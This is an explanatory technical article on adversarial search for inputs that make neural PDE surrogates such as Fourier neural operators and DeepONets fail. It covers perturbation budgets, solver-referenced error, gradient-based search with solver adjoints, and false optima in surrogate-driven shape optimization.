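# Adversarial search for inputs that make neural PDE surrogates fail

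## Neural PDE surrogates and why average test error is not enough

A partial differential equation (PDE) relates the rates at which a quantity, such as the velocity of a fluid or the pressure of groundwater, changes in space and time. Few PDEs of practical interest have solutions that can be written as a formula, so engineers compute them with a solver, a program that divides space and time into small pieces and calculates the quantity on each. Solvers are accurate when used carefully, but they are often slow. A neural PDE surrogate is a neural network trained to predict the solver's output directly from the same input. Adversarial search means deliberately looking for the inputs on which the surrogate is most wrong.

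Surrogates are attractive because they are fast. Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, list design optimization, uncertainty quantification and weather forecasting as typical uses, all of which involve solving the same kind of problem many times. In an early example, from *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations*, Li, Kovachki and colleagues (2020) had to run a flow model 30,000 times to reconstruct the starting state of a fluid from sparse measurements. The solver took 2.2 seconds per run, or more than 18 hours in total, while their surrogate took 0.005 seconds per run, or two and a half minutes in total. In Huang and Stuart's three benchmarks, surrogates were faster than well-chosen solvers at low to moderate accuracy, but solvers were faster when the required accuracy was high.

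### Three benchmark equations

Li and colleagues tested their surrogate on three equations that later searches for failures have used again and again. The simplest is Burgers' equation, which describes a viscous fluid moving along a line:

$$\partial_t u + \partial_x\left(u^2/2\right) = \nu\,\partial_{xx} u$$

Here $u(x,t)$ is the velocity at position $x$ and time $t$, and $\nu$ is the viscosity. The term in $u^2$ steepens waves and the viscous term smooths them. The equation alone has infinitely many solutions, so we need an initial condition and a boundary condition to pick out one. The initial condition is the velocity $u_0(x)$ everywhere at time zero, and the boundary condition fixes what happens at the ends of the line. The benchmark uses a periodic boundary condition, which joins the right end to the left, as on a ring. The surrogate receives $u_0$ and must return the velocity at time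 one.

Darcy flow describes fluid seeping through a porous material such as rock, after everything has settled down:

$$-\nabla\cdot\left(a(x)\,\nabla u(x)\right) = f(x)$$

This equation does not involve time, so there is no initial condition. The unknown $u$ is the pressure on a unit square, the boundary condition is $u=0$ along the edge, and the source term $f$ equals 1 everywhere. The input is the coefficient field $a(x)$, which describes how easily fluid passes through each point. In the benchmark, $a$ takes only two values, 12 and 3, in irregular patches. Although the equation is linear in $u$, the map from $a$ to $u$ is not linear.

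The third benchmark is the Navier–Stokes equation for an incompressible fluid in two dimensions, written in terms of the vorticity $w$, the local spin of the fluid:

$$\partial_t w + u\cdot\nabla w = \nu\,\Delta w + f$$

In this equation $u$ is the velocity, which follows from $w$, and $f$ is a fixed stirring force. The surrogate receives the vorticity over the first ten units of time and predicts it at later times. Lower viscosity makes the flow more chaotic and the task harder.

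For all three, Li and colleagues sampled inputs from a fixed distribution, a Gaussian random field, which produces irregular functions with a chosen degree of smoothness. For Darcy flow, they then thresholded the field so that it took only the two permitted values. They ran a solver on each input to get the matching solution. Every average error they report is an average over inputs generated this way.

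### How the networks produce a solution

A neural operator is a surrogate that maps an input function, such as an initial condition or coefficient field, to a solution function. Once trained, it computes the solution for a new input in a single forward pass. The two best-known designs are the Fourier neural operator and the DeepONet.

A Fourier neural operator (FNO) first expands the input at each grid point into a list of numbers, called channels. It then applies a stack of Fourier layers, four in the original design, and finally converts the channels back into the predicted solution. Within a layer the network

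1. rewrites its data as a sum of waves, by a fast Fourier transform;
2. keeps only the lowest frequencies (up to 12 in each direction for the two-dimensional problems) and multiplies each by a learned matrix;
3. transforms the result back to ordinary space, adds a learned linear transformation of the data at each point, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function.

In symbols, $v_{\text{next}} = \sigma\left(Wv + \mathcal{F}^{-1}(R\cdot\mathcal{F}v)\right)$, where $R$ holds the learned matrices for the frequencies, $W$ is the pointwise transformation and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. Each wave extends over the whole domain, so distant points affect one another within a single layer. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025), a review, stresses this advantage over ordinary convolutional networks. The nonlinear steps can put back fine detail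 that the filtering removes, so the output is not confined to low frequencies. For one Navier–Stokes solution, keeping only the lowest 20 frequencies left an error of about 2%, yet the FNO reached 1% or less with 12.

A DeepONet, the design that Lu and colleagues presented in *Learning nonlinear operators via DeepONet*, splits the work between two networks. The branch network reads the input function at a fixed set of sensor points and returns $p$ numbers. The trunk network reads a location $\xi$ at which someone wants the solution and returns $p$ numbers of its own. The prediction is their dot product:

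$$F(a)(\xi) = \sum_{j=1}^{p} b_j(a)\,t_j(\xi)$$

A DeepONet's trunk functions $t_j$ stay fixed after training, so every prediction is a weighted sum of the same $p$ functions, as *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) explains. If the true solution for some input has a feature that no such sum can reproduce, the DeepONet will get that feature wrong whatever weights the branch network supplies.

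A physics-informed neural network (PINN) works differently. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, trained a network $u_\theta(t,x)$ that takes only a time and a position and returns the solution at that point. Their training loss has two parts:

$$\frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{i}\left|u_\theta(t_i,x_i)-u_i\right|^2 + \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{j}\left|r_\theta(t_j,x_j)\right|^2$$

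The first sum compares the network with known initial and boundary values. In the second, $r_\theta$ is what remains after inserting the network's output into the PDE and moving every term to one side, so it is zero for an exact solution. The PDE residual is the amount by which a predicted field fails to satisfy the equation and its boundary and initial conditions. The loss penalizes every part of this residual, and training needs no solver output inside the domain. For Burgers' equation with the initial condition $-\sin(\pi x)$, Raissi and colleagues used 100 initial and boundary values and 10,000 interior points. After about a minute of training, the prediction differed from the exact solution by 0.067%.

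That network solves the PDE for only one initial condition, which is part of the loss, so a different initial condition requires retraining. A plain PINN thus has no input function for an adversary to alter, and a search can only look for times and places where the residual is large. Wang, Wang and Perdikaris (2021), in *Learning the solution operator of parametric partial differential equations with physics-informed DeepONets*, combined the two ideas by training a DeepONet on the PDE residual over many random input functions. The trained model accepts new input functions without retraining, and its training needs no solver solutions.

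### What an average over test samples measures

The usual yardstick is the relative L2 error. For an input $a$, with $F$ the surrogate and $G$ the solver, it is

$$\frac{\lVert F(a)-G(a)\rVert_2}{\lVert G(a)\rVert_2}$$

that is, the root-mean-square size of the mistake divided by that of the solver's solution. Researchers compute it on held-out samples, which come from the same recipe as the training data but play no part in training, and report the mean. Li and colleagues typically trained on 1,000 samples and tested on 200. Their FNO averaged about 1.5% on Burgers' equation and 1% on Darcy flow. On Navier–Stokes the best version averaged 0.9% at the highest viscosity and almost 16% at the lowest.

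Such a mean estimates the error to expect on the next random draw from the recipe, but it can easily miss rare failures. If a surrogate fails badly on one input in a thousand, a test set of 200 will contain no such input with probability $0.999^{200}$, or about 82%. Even if one does turn up, with an error of 100% among 199 samples with errors of 1%, the mean rises only from 1% to 1.5%. A model that was slightly worse on every input could produce the same rise. Inputs that the recipe practically never generates have almost no effect on the mean.

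Papers sometimes also report the error on the worst test sample. For a physics-informed DeepONet on Burgers' equation, Wang and colleagues give a mean error of 1.38% and show a worst example at 3.30%. But they also give a standard deviation of 1.64 percentage points, which would be possible with that mean and maximum only if nearly all the errors were either zero or at the maximum, so some errors were probably larger than 3.30%. *A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation* (2026) examined the largest errors directly, in surrogates that predict temperature fields. Its most accurate model, which was physics-informed, had a worst error 15.6 times its mean. All the significant errors occurred on inputs outside the range of the training data, but the model can still be accurate on many inputs outside that range, so distance from the training data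 doesn't reliably predict failure.

Average test error gives little assurance to someone who depends on a single prediction. Roy, Nayak and Goswami (2025) observe in *ANCHOR* that engineers usually query a surrogate for one or a few operating conditions and base a design or safety decision on the answer.

One remedy is to prepare a set of harder tests. *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families* (2026) trains 750 neural operators and divides each one's worst error over a grid of stress tests by its ordinary test error. Such a grid finds the failures its designers thought of. Another option is to draw many more random samples, but this can also miss the largest errors. *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (2026) compares targeted search with up to 100,000 random draws on a simulated neural operator that computes with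 waves, and the search finds larger errors. The search varied the simulated hardware rather than the PDE input, but the statistical difficulty is the same.

### Who runs into rare failures

Someone may tamper with a surrogate's inputs. For example, a plant might feed live sensor readings to a surrogate that acts as a digital twin, a running model of one particular machine. An attacker who can alter a few of those readings may be able to push the prediction far from the truth. This is the threat behind the 2026 attacks on surrogates of a reactor heat exchanger.

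The other reason for concern applies even without an attacker. Suppose an optimizer tries thousands of car shapes and keeps those with the lowest predicted drag. It tends to favor shapes whose drag the surrogate underestimates, so in effect it carries out an adversarial search by accident. Li and colleagues consider the FNO's differentiability a strength because it makes the model easy to use in PDE-constrained optimization, but the same gradients can also be used to search for errors deliberately.

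Safety checks have a similar problem because they are meant to cover rare and extreme conditions. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) estimates the probability that a slope of uneven soil will fail. With a simple linear surrogate, the estimate was 0.067% when the training data included samples chosen to cover the failure region, and 0.16% when it didn't. This error overestimated the risk, but another could underestimate it. Surrogates are also starting to be used in control. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) uses an FNO in a reachability computation, which finds the states from which a system can still reach a goal or avoid a hazard.

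### Searching, and what counts as the right answer

A search starts from an unmodified, or clean, input $x$ and adds a change $\delta$. The perturbation budget limits that change. It is often a bound on size, $\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon$, which confines the search to a ball around $x$. It can also cap the number of places that may change. For Darcy flow, *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (Sun, 2026) let the search flip a set number of grid cells between 3 and 12. A white-box search uses gradients computed through the surrogate to find the small changes that raise the error fastest. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness for Fourier Neural Operators* (Adesoji and Chen, 2022), the first study of its kind, used a white-box search. A black-box search uses only the surrogate's outputs for chosen inputs, so it suits a surrogate whose internals are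 secret or one that gives no usable gradients.

Most of these methods come from image classification, where a small change to the input is assumed to leave the correct answer unchanged. In the textbook example, an attacker alters a photograph of a panda so slightly that nobody notices, and the classifier's answer switches to "gibbon". The picture still shows a panda, so any change of answer is a mistake. This assumption does not carry over to PDEs. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *StablePDENet* that changing the input of a PDE changes the physical problem, and in general its exact solution too. A surrogate that gave the same output after such a change would therefore often be wrong.

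It therefore matters a great deal what a search compares the prediction with. Sun separates three quantities:

- output change, $\lVert F(x+\delta)-F(x)\rVert$, which compares the surrogate with itself;
- fixed-reference error, $\lVert F(x+\delta)-G(x)\rVert$, which keeps the solver's solution for the clean input, as if it were a label;
- solver-referenced error, $\lVert F(x+\delta)-G(x+\delta)\rVert$, which runs the solver again at the changed input.

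For example, in Darcy flow, multiplying the whole coefficient field by 1.1 divides the exact pressure by 1.1 everywhere. A perfect surrogate would then have an output change and a fixed-reference error of about 9% each, although it has made no mistake. A surrogate that ignored the change in the coefficient would have an output change of zero and a solver-referenced error of 10%. Only the solver-referenced error ranks the two surrogates correctly. It can also reveal real failures, as in one of Sun's Navier–Stokes examples, where a search within the budget raised it from 34.8 to 263.9.

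Readers of any reported failure therefore need to check whether the error was measured against a fresh solver run at the changed input. Surrogates exist to avoid such runs. At the speeds Li and colleagues measured, one solver run takes as long as 440 surrogate predictions, and a search may try thousands of inputs, so researchers may be tempted to use a reference that takes less time to compute.

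## Choosing which inputs may change and by how much

The choice of which input values a search may change, and by how much, affects what a failure means. A surrogate that fails when the search alters every grid value independently may still be reliable on every input that a real experiment could produce. A more restricted search can miss failures. For example, a surrogate that withstands every change built from three smooth waves may fail when the search adds a fourth.

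### From inputs to search variables

A computer stores an initial condition as values on a grid, so the simplest choice is to make each value a variable. For Burgers' equation, Sun searched over 1,024 such variables. The changed function must still be a valid input for the equation. On a ring, for example, its two ends have to match. The surrogate in the Navier–Stokes benchmark takes ten successive vorticity fields as input, and if a search changed all ten independently, the sequence would usually not be a possible flow. Sun's search therefore changes only the first field, and the solver computes the other nine from it.

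The change can also be a sum of a few waves, $\delta(x)=\sum_n \beta_n\phi_n(x)$, where the search varies only the amplitudes $\beta_n$. Huang and colleagues do this for the Helmholtz equation, which describes steady waves. They write the source term, the function that drives the waves, as a sum of ten sine waves $\phi_n(x)=\sqrt{2}\sin(n\pi x)$. The search then has ten variables, however fine the grid is.

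If a surrogate accepts boundary data, such as the temperature along the edge of a plate, the search can vary it at each edge point or as a few waves running around the edge. In a time-dependent problem, the boundary values at time zero should match the initial condition, because otherwise the changed input contains an artificial jump. Huang and colleagues mention boundary conditions as a possible input but don't test them, and Sun keeps them fixed, so neither set of results covers errors in boundary data.

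For a coefficient field, the main constraint is which values are allowed. Permeability must be positive, and the Darcy benchmark permits only two values, so Sun's search either flips a cell to the other value or leaves it unchanged. On an 85 × 85 grid, Sun allowed between 100 and 875 flips, or about 1.4% to 12% of the cells. The flipped fields contain only permitted values, but they may not resemble the training data, because the benchmark generates connected patches and a limit on flips still allows isolated cells scattered across the grid.

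The search can vary scalar operating parameters, such as an inlet temperature or a flow speed, directly. They have different units, so each needs its own limit, usually set relative to its normal variation. The heat-exchanger attacks, for example, use limits of one standard deviation, and weather observations need similar limits. A scalar can also change how sensitive the solution is to other inputs. In Huang and colleagues' Helmholtz problem, lowering the wavenumber from 11.0 to 9.5, which is close to resonance, makes the exact solution up to 17 times as sensitive to the source. The same limit on changes to the source then allows a much larger change in the correct answer.

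### Three budgets and the effect of the grid

Most budgets limit one of three quantities:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2=\Big(\sum_i\delta_i^2\Big)^{1/2},\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_0=\text{number of nonzero }\delta_i$$

The pointwise norm $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change at any single point. The L2 norm measures the overall size of the change, so a limit on it allows either a large change in one place or small changes everywhere. The count $\lVert\delta\rVert_0$ is the number of entries that change. A search that limits this count also needs a limit on the size of each change, unless each entry has only one alternative value, as in Darcy flow.

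The plain L2 norm of a change to the input depends on the number of grid points. Suppose a search adds $\delta(x) = 0.1$ everywhere on an interval of length one. With $N$ grid points, the norm of this change is $0.1\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.8 on 64 points and 3.2 on 1,024, although the function is the same. Dividing the sum of squares by $N$ before taking the square root gives a function norm, which approximates $\left(\int\delta(x)^2\,dx\right)^{1/2}$ and equals 0.1 on both grids.

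| | 64 points | 1,024 points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain L2 norm of a constant change of 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Function norm of the same change | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Root-mean-square change allowed by a plain L2 budget of 1 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| Fastest oscillation allowed by a pointwise budget | 32 cycles | 512 cycles |
| Tallest single-point spike allowed by a function-norm budget of 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

A pointwise budget has a different problem, which is that the same height limit allows faster oscillations on a finer grid. With a limit of 0.1, neighboring points can move by +0.1 and −0.1, which changes the slope between them by about 13 on 64 points and 205 on 1,024. This matters for Burgers' equation because it directly includes the slope of the velocity.

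The function norm gives a given smooth change the same size on every grid. But as the last row of the table shows, the set of allowed changes still grows as the grid gets finer, because a narrower spike can be taller for the same energy. To keep the set the same, the search must also exclude features that only the finer grid can represent.

These conventions can make published budgets hard to interpret. Sun's Navier–Stokes budgets run from 8 to 64, for a field whose values are typically around one. They appear to be plain L2 norms on a 256 × 256 grid, in which case they allow a root-mean-square change of only 0.03 to 0.25. Reported errors can be hard to interpret too. For the largest Burgers budget, Sun reports the error of the strongest attack as 0.7262 in one table and $7.092\times10^{-4}$ in another, which divides the same result by the 1,024 grid points.

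If the entries are grid cells, a limit on how many may change also depends on the grid. Flipping 100 cells changes 1.4% of the Darcy square on an 85 × 85 grid but only 0.35% on a 170 × 170 grid. If the entries are physical sensors, the limit means the same thing on any solver grid.

### Jagged and smooth changes

Huang and colleagues define two sets of allowed changes that differ mainly in smoothness. The pointwise set contains every change with $|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$ at all grid points, provided the new input is still physically admissible. The band-limited set contains only sums of chosen waves, with

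$$\lVert\beta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\lVert c\rVert_2$$

where $c$ holds the amplitudes of the waves in the clean input. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 thus allows a change 5% as large as the input itself. Because the sine waves are orthonormal, $\lVert\beta\rVert_2$ equals the function norm of the change, so this budget does not depend on the grid.

The pointwise set allows changes that jump up and down between neighboring grid points. Huang and colleagues present it as a conservative stress test and say it isn't meant to represent smooth measurement noise. For the Poisson equation, $-u''=f$, they trained a physics-informed DeepONet on cubic polynomial source functions $f$, sampled at 100 points. Changes with $\varepsilon=0.05$ raised the mean relative L2 error from 6.6% to 791%. The search maximized the fixed-reference error, but the 791% is a solver-referenced error, measured against a new reference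 solution for each changed source.

This was a real failure, because the exact solution changed by only 0.008 per unit of change in the source, while the surrogate's prediction changed by 9.7. Solving the Poisson equation amounts to integrating the source twice, which smooths out jagged changes. The surrogate's training data contained nothing jagged, so it could not have learned this smoothing.

For the Helmholtz equation, Huang and colleagues used the band-limited set. At a wavenumber of 11.0, a 5% change raised the error of the same type of surrogate only from 32.6% to 34.7%. The small increase may not be due to smoothness, because the two searches used different equations and the Helmholtz surrogate was already inaccurate on clean inputs. Isolating the effect of smoothness would require running both searches on one surrogate.

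A failure in the pointwise set shows that some array of values within $\varepsilon$ of the clean input makes the surrogate wrong. This matters if an attacker can overwrite the whole input file, but it doesn't show that a physical disturbance could produce such an array. A failure in the band-limited set is more worrying for ordinary use, because it needs only smooth changes. However, if a search over ten waves finds no failure, the surrogate may still fail on a wave outside those ten.

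An L2 budget alone doesn't make changes smooth. Sun mainly uses L2 budgets, arguing that they give smoother and more plausible initial conditions, but the changes found by Sun's strongest attack on Burgers and Navier–Stokes were visibly high-frequency. Huang and colleagues point out that smoothness comes from restricting the waves, not from the norm.

### Changing a shape

Geometry is harder to search over because moving each surface point independently would produce bumps that no factory would make and a solver might not handle. Engineers instead describe a shape with a few parameters. For airfoils, the cross-sections of wings, a common method is the class-shape transformation (CST), which multiplies a basic profile by an adjustable smooth curve. The CST coefficients in *Geometry Aware Operator Transformer as an Efficient and Accurate Neural Surrogate* (2025) influence the radius of the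 leading edge, the angle at the trailing edge, and the maximum thickness and its position.

*Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization* (Fan, Bin and colleagues, 2026) places boxes around the parts of a car's body that may change. Each box has three displacements, along the car's length, width and height, and design rules set lower and upper limits for each. An adversarial search could use the same variables and limits, so that any failure it found would occur on a shape that engineers might consider.

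Few published searches deliberately attack a surrogate of the flow around a shape. *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) comes closest, with an experiment on NNfoil-C, a physics-informed network for airfoils. Unlike a plain PINN, NNfoil-C takes flow conditions and 12 CST shape parameters as inputs as well as a position, so one network covers many airfoils. The attack used gradients to shift 200 points on the airfoil surface by 3% of their coordinates. In six test cases, the surface pressure error was almost always above 10% and reached 20%, while random shifts of the same size generally left it below 10%.

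Zhang and colleagues' attack slightly changed the positions at which the network predicted pressure, but left the airfoil's shape parameters alone. They compared the predictions with a reference solution for the original surface, so they measured a fixed-reference error, part of which may be a real difference in pressure between the old and new positions. They avoided changing the shape because even a small change might significantly alter the real flow, but a search needs a new solver run in exactly that case. In the same paper's experiment on methane molecules, they did rerun the reference calculation at the changed atomic positions.

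Computing time may be one reason such attacks are rare. *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 103 aerodynamic design tasks, lists 90 CPU-hours for one simulation of a passenger car and 0.02 for the surrogate. Airfoil simulations are much faster. XFOIL, the reference program in the airfoil tasks, takes about half a second per run, so a search could check 1,000 candidates against it in under ten minutes.

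### False optima in design

Shape optimization through a surrogate is the nearest substitute for a deliberate attack. The optimizer follows the surrogate's derivatives, which can be badly wrong even where the predictions are accurate. Suppose a car's drag exceeds its minimum by $z^2$, where $z$ is a shape parameter, and the surrogate predicts $z^2+0.01\sin(100z)$. The prediction is never off by more than 0.01, but its derivative, $2z+\cos(100z)$, is off by as much as 1, which creates false minima as far out as $z\approx0.47$. An optimizer that stops there produces a shape with an excess drag of about 0.22, more than 20 times the largest prediction error.

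Gong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Derivative-Informed Neural Operators with Application to Risk-Averse Shape Optimization*, bound this kind of error. Let $J$ be the true objective and $J_F$ the surrogate's version of it. If the curvature of $J$ is at least $\mu>0$ everywhere, then the true optimum $z^*$ and any point $z_F$ where the surrogate's derivative is zero satisfy

$$\lVert z_F-z^*\rVert\le\frac{1}{\mu}\,\lVert\nabla J(z_F)-\nabla J_F(z_F)\rVert$$

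In the example, $\mu=2$, so no false minimum can be farther than 0.5 from the true one. Yao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Derivative-Informed Fourier Neural Operator*, prove a similar bound that depends on the errors in both the surrogate's output and its derivatives. Both groups therefore train surrogates to match the solver's derivatives as well as its solutions. In three design problems, Gong and colleagues got more reliable results this way than with surrogates trained on solutions alone.

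Ordinary test error can hide mistakes about how a change of shape affects drag. *Benchmarking Convolutional Neural Network and Graph Neural Network based Surrogate Models* (Jacob, Mrosek and colleagues, 2025) compared two surrogates of car drag. Their mean errors were 2.3 and 3.8 drag counts (in car aerodynamics, one count is a drag coefficient of 0.001), but both correctly predicted whether a change of shape would raise or lower the drag only about 77% of the time.

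Optimizers do seem to exploit such errors. In the car task of Fazliani and colleagues, every optimizer produced a visibly unrealistic car with a drooping rear and very low predicted drag. They judge that the optimizers were probably exploiting the surrogate, but the benchmark has no flow simulation for cars, so the solver-referenced error is unknown. For airfoils, the surrogate's lift-to-drag ratio differed from XFOIL's by about 9% for the best design and by up to 18% for some others. The surrogate's mean drag errors are much smaller, from 0.37% to 2.0% depending on the type of flow, although taking a ratio also amplifies errors.

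A surrogate can also give a reasonable estimate for the final design even if it matches the solver poorly during optimization. In *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model* (2026), one surrogate's lift-to-drag predictions along the optimization path had an $R^2$ of only 0.33 against simulation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. But for the final design, it predicted 6.43 and the simulation gave 6.62.

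False optima can be avoided. *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization* (2026) used a surrogate to optimize 100 cars and a learned model of car shapes to keep them realistic, and simulations confirmed that the drag fell. Fan and colleagues run the solver on any design that lies too far from the training data, and retrain the surrogate if its prediction disagrees with the solver's result. Simulations of their final designs confirmed drag reductions of roughly 4% to 10%.

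An optimizer tends to select shapes whose drag the surrogate underestimates, so someone testing a surrogate for design use should search specifically for such shapes, within the optimizer's limits. The table lists suggested starting points for this and three other common questions.

| Question | What the search may change | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Could a faulty sensor cause a large error? | Readings of the existing sensors | One or a few sensors, each within its plausible range of faults |
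| Could someone tamper with the input? | Every value the attacker can overwrite | The number of values within reach, each inside the limits that automatic checks accept |
| Could a design optimizer settle on a false optimum? | The optimizer's own shape parameters | The optimizer's upper and lower limits, with no requirement to stay near a clean input |
| How does the surrogate cope with general stress? | Grid values in one search, amplitudes of a few waves in another | A function norm relative to the size of the clean input, with the grid and the highest wave stated |

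## Searching with gradients, and what it did to Fourier neural operators

A neural network is differentiable, so one backward pass gives the derivative of the error with respect to every input value. For an input of 1,024 grid values, this replaces more than 1,000 trial runs that each nudge one value. White-box searches, including those of Adesoji and Chen and Sun, use these derivatives.

### Projected gradient descent

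The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2018. Despite its name, it climbs, because the aim is to raise the error. Given a clean input $x$, a budget $\varepsilon$ and a step size $\alpha$, a search for solver-referenced error works like this:

1. Pick a starting change $\delta$ within the budget, usually at random.
2. Run the surrogate and the solver at $x+\delta$ and compute the difference between their outputs.
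3. Compute the gradient $g$ of the error with respect to $\delta$.
4. Move $\delta$ by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the error fastest.
5. If $\delta$ now exceeds the budget, move it back to the nearest change that doesn't. This is the projection.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times and keep the change with the largest error.
7. Start again from other random changes and keep the worst result overall.

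The fastest direction in step 4 depends on how the budget measures size. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the general rule that it is the direction of unit size with the largest inner product with $g$. Under a pointwise budget, this direction is the sign of $g$, so every grid value moves up or down by $\alpha$, and the projection clips each change to $\pm\varepsilon$. Under an L2 budget, the direction is $g/\lVert g\rVert_2$, and the projection shrinks the whole change by a single factor.

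The gradient describes the error only near the current input, so it is less reliable for one large step than for a series of small ones. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), repeated small steps and random starts make PGD much more effective than the one-step method.

In Darcy flow the coefficient can only be 3 or 12, so the search can't change it gradually. Sun instead uses the gradient to rank the grid cells. Flipping cell $i$ changes its coefficient by $+9$ or $-9$, and multiplying that change by the gradient $g_i$ predicts how much the flip will raise the error. The search flips the cells with the largest positive predictions, up to the budget. These predictions are rough because a jump between 3 and 12 is not a small change.

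### Why the solver's gradient matters

Write $e = F(x+\delta)-G(x+\delta)$ for the difference between surrogate and solver. The gradient of half its squared size is

$$g = (DF-DG)^{\top}e$$

where $DF$ and $DG$ are the Jacobians, the tables of how each output value of the surrogate and of the solver changes with each input value. A cheaper search runs the solver at every step but treats its output as a constant when it computes the gradient. This drops $DG$ and leaves $DF^{\top}e$.

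The gradient that treats the solver's answer as fixed takes less compute, but it can point the wrong way. Suppose the input and output are single numbers, the solver returns $G(x)=x$, and the surrogate returns $F(x)=0.9x+0.05$. At $x=1$, the surrogate returns 0.95, which is 0.05 too low. If the correct answer stayed at 1, lowering $x$ would increase the error, so this gradient points toward smaller $x$. But the correct answer falls faster than the prediction, and at $x=0.8$ the error is only 0.03. The full gradient, which includes the change in the solver's answer, points toward larger $x$, and at $x=1.2$ the error is 0.07.

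This happened in Sun's experiments. On 50 Burgers inputs, the mean squared error started at $1.02\times10^{-4}$. A search with the full gradient raised it to $2.73\times10^{-4}$, while a search that treated the solver output as constant lowered it to $0.92\times10^{-4}$. On Darcy flow, with up to 437 flips, the error started at $0.63\times10^{-7}$. The full gradient raised it to $7.38\times10^{-7}$, while treating the solver output as constant lowered it to $0.54\times10^{-7}$.

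The likely reason is that a well-trained FNO responds to most input changes much as the solver does. Sun compared the Jacobians of the Burgers surrogate and the solver at five inputs. The input change that moved the surrogate's output most was within about 5 degrees of the one that moved the solver's output most, and the surrogate's response was about 5% weaker, similar to the example with $0.9x$. A search that follows only the surrogate's gradient mostly makes changes that move both outputs together. The full gradient subtracts this shared response and leaves the changes to which the two respond differently.

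Searching with the full gradient doesn't always find the largest error, however. In the Navier–Stokes problem, the solver computes nine of the surrogate's ten input fields, so a change to the first field also affects the prediction through the solver. Sun tried ignoring some of these routes when computing the gradient. The full gradient found the largest error on all 20 inputs at the smallest budget, but on only 3 of 20 at the largest. At the largest budget, a search that ignored the route through the first five computed fields reached a slightly higher average error, 329.9 against 324.6. Even an exact gradient only describes how the error changes near the current input, and a large budget lets the search move far from its starting point.

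### Differentiating a solver, and what it costs

Automatic differentiation is one way to compute $DG^{\top}e$. If the solver is written in a framework such as JAX or PyTorch, the framework records each operation and applies the chain rule backward from the result.

The other way is an adjoint solve, which is especially simple for a steady problem. On a grid, Darcy flow becomes a linear system $A(a)u=f$, whose matrix $A$ depends on the coefficients $a$. Solving one more linear system, $A^{\top}\lambda=e$, gives the derivative for every cell:

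$$\left(DG^{\top}e\right)_i=-\lambda^{\top}\frac{\partial A}{\partial a_i}u$$

On an 85 × 85 grid, one extra solve thus supplies all 7,225 derivatives.

The search needs only the product $DG^{\top}e$, not the whole Jacobian. Sun points out that an older solver with its own adjoint code can therefore be used even if JAX and PyTorch can't differentiate it. The user holds the surrogate's prediction fixed, uses the adjoint code to compute the gradient of half the squared difference between solver and prediction, and adds the surrogate's contribution to the gradient. The adjoint must cover the inputs that the search changes, but many engineering adjoints cover only design parameters. Without any derivative, one could estimate the gradient by nudging each input value up and down in turn, but a 256 × 256 field would then need 131,072 solver runs per search step.

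Computing gradients through a simulation over time also takes a lot of memory. A solver that only runs forward can discard each state once it has computed the next one, but the backward pass goes through the steps in reverse and needs those states again. Sun's Navier–Stokes solver takes 4,000 steps, and storing one field from each takes about 1 GiB. The intermediate results within each step need far more. In one measurement, a forward run took 46 MiB of GPU memory and a run with a backward pass took 32 GiB, about 700 times as much. Three-dimensional flow on a 256 × 256 × 256 grid would need about 250 GiB for the stored fields alone.

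Checkpointing reduces this by saving only some of the states and recomputing the others, one segment at a time, during the backward pass. With $N$ steps and $K$ saved states, the program holds roughly $K+N/K$ states at once, which is smallest when $K=\sqrt{N}$. For 4,000 steps, the program then holds about 126 states instead of 4,000. Real programs don't follow the formula exactly, and the fastest setting that Sun measured used segments of 20 steps, or 200 saved states. In a test on Burgers' equation, checkpointing left the gradient exactly the same.

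The table gives the time and GPU memory for one step of Sun's searches. Sun measured memory differently for different equations, so the memory figures are comparable only within a row.

| | No solver run | Solver output only | Solver output and gradient | Same, with checkpointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, 50 inputs | 0.009 s, 0.35 GiB | 0.17 s, 0.35 GiB | 0.63 s, 3.4 GiB | 0.79 s, 0.47 GiB |
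| Darcy flow, 20 inputs | 0.043 s, 3.1 GiB | 0.055 s, 3.1 GiB | 0.078 s, 3.1 GiB | not needed |
| Navier–Stokes, 1 input | 0.42 s, 5.1 GiB | 1.9 s, 5.1 GiB | 7.2 s, 20.7 GiB | 8.3 s, 5.3 GiB |

For Darcy flow, the solver's gradient takes so little compute that there is hardly any reason to leave it out. For Navier–Stokes, a 50-step search on a single input takes about six minutes, or seven with checkpointing, which is practical for testing a surrogate on a few dozen inputs but not on thousands.

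### Additive and replacement steps

Ordinary PGD adds each step to the change it has already built up. Sun also tested a replacement step, which throws the old change away and uses the whole budget in the direction of the latest gradient:

$$\text{additive: }\ \delta\leftarrow\Pi\!\left(\delta+\alpha\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}\right)\qquad\qquad \text{replacement: }\ \delta\leftarrow\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

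Here $\Pi$ is the projection back to the budget.

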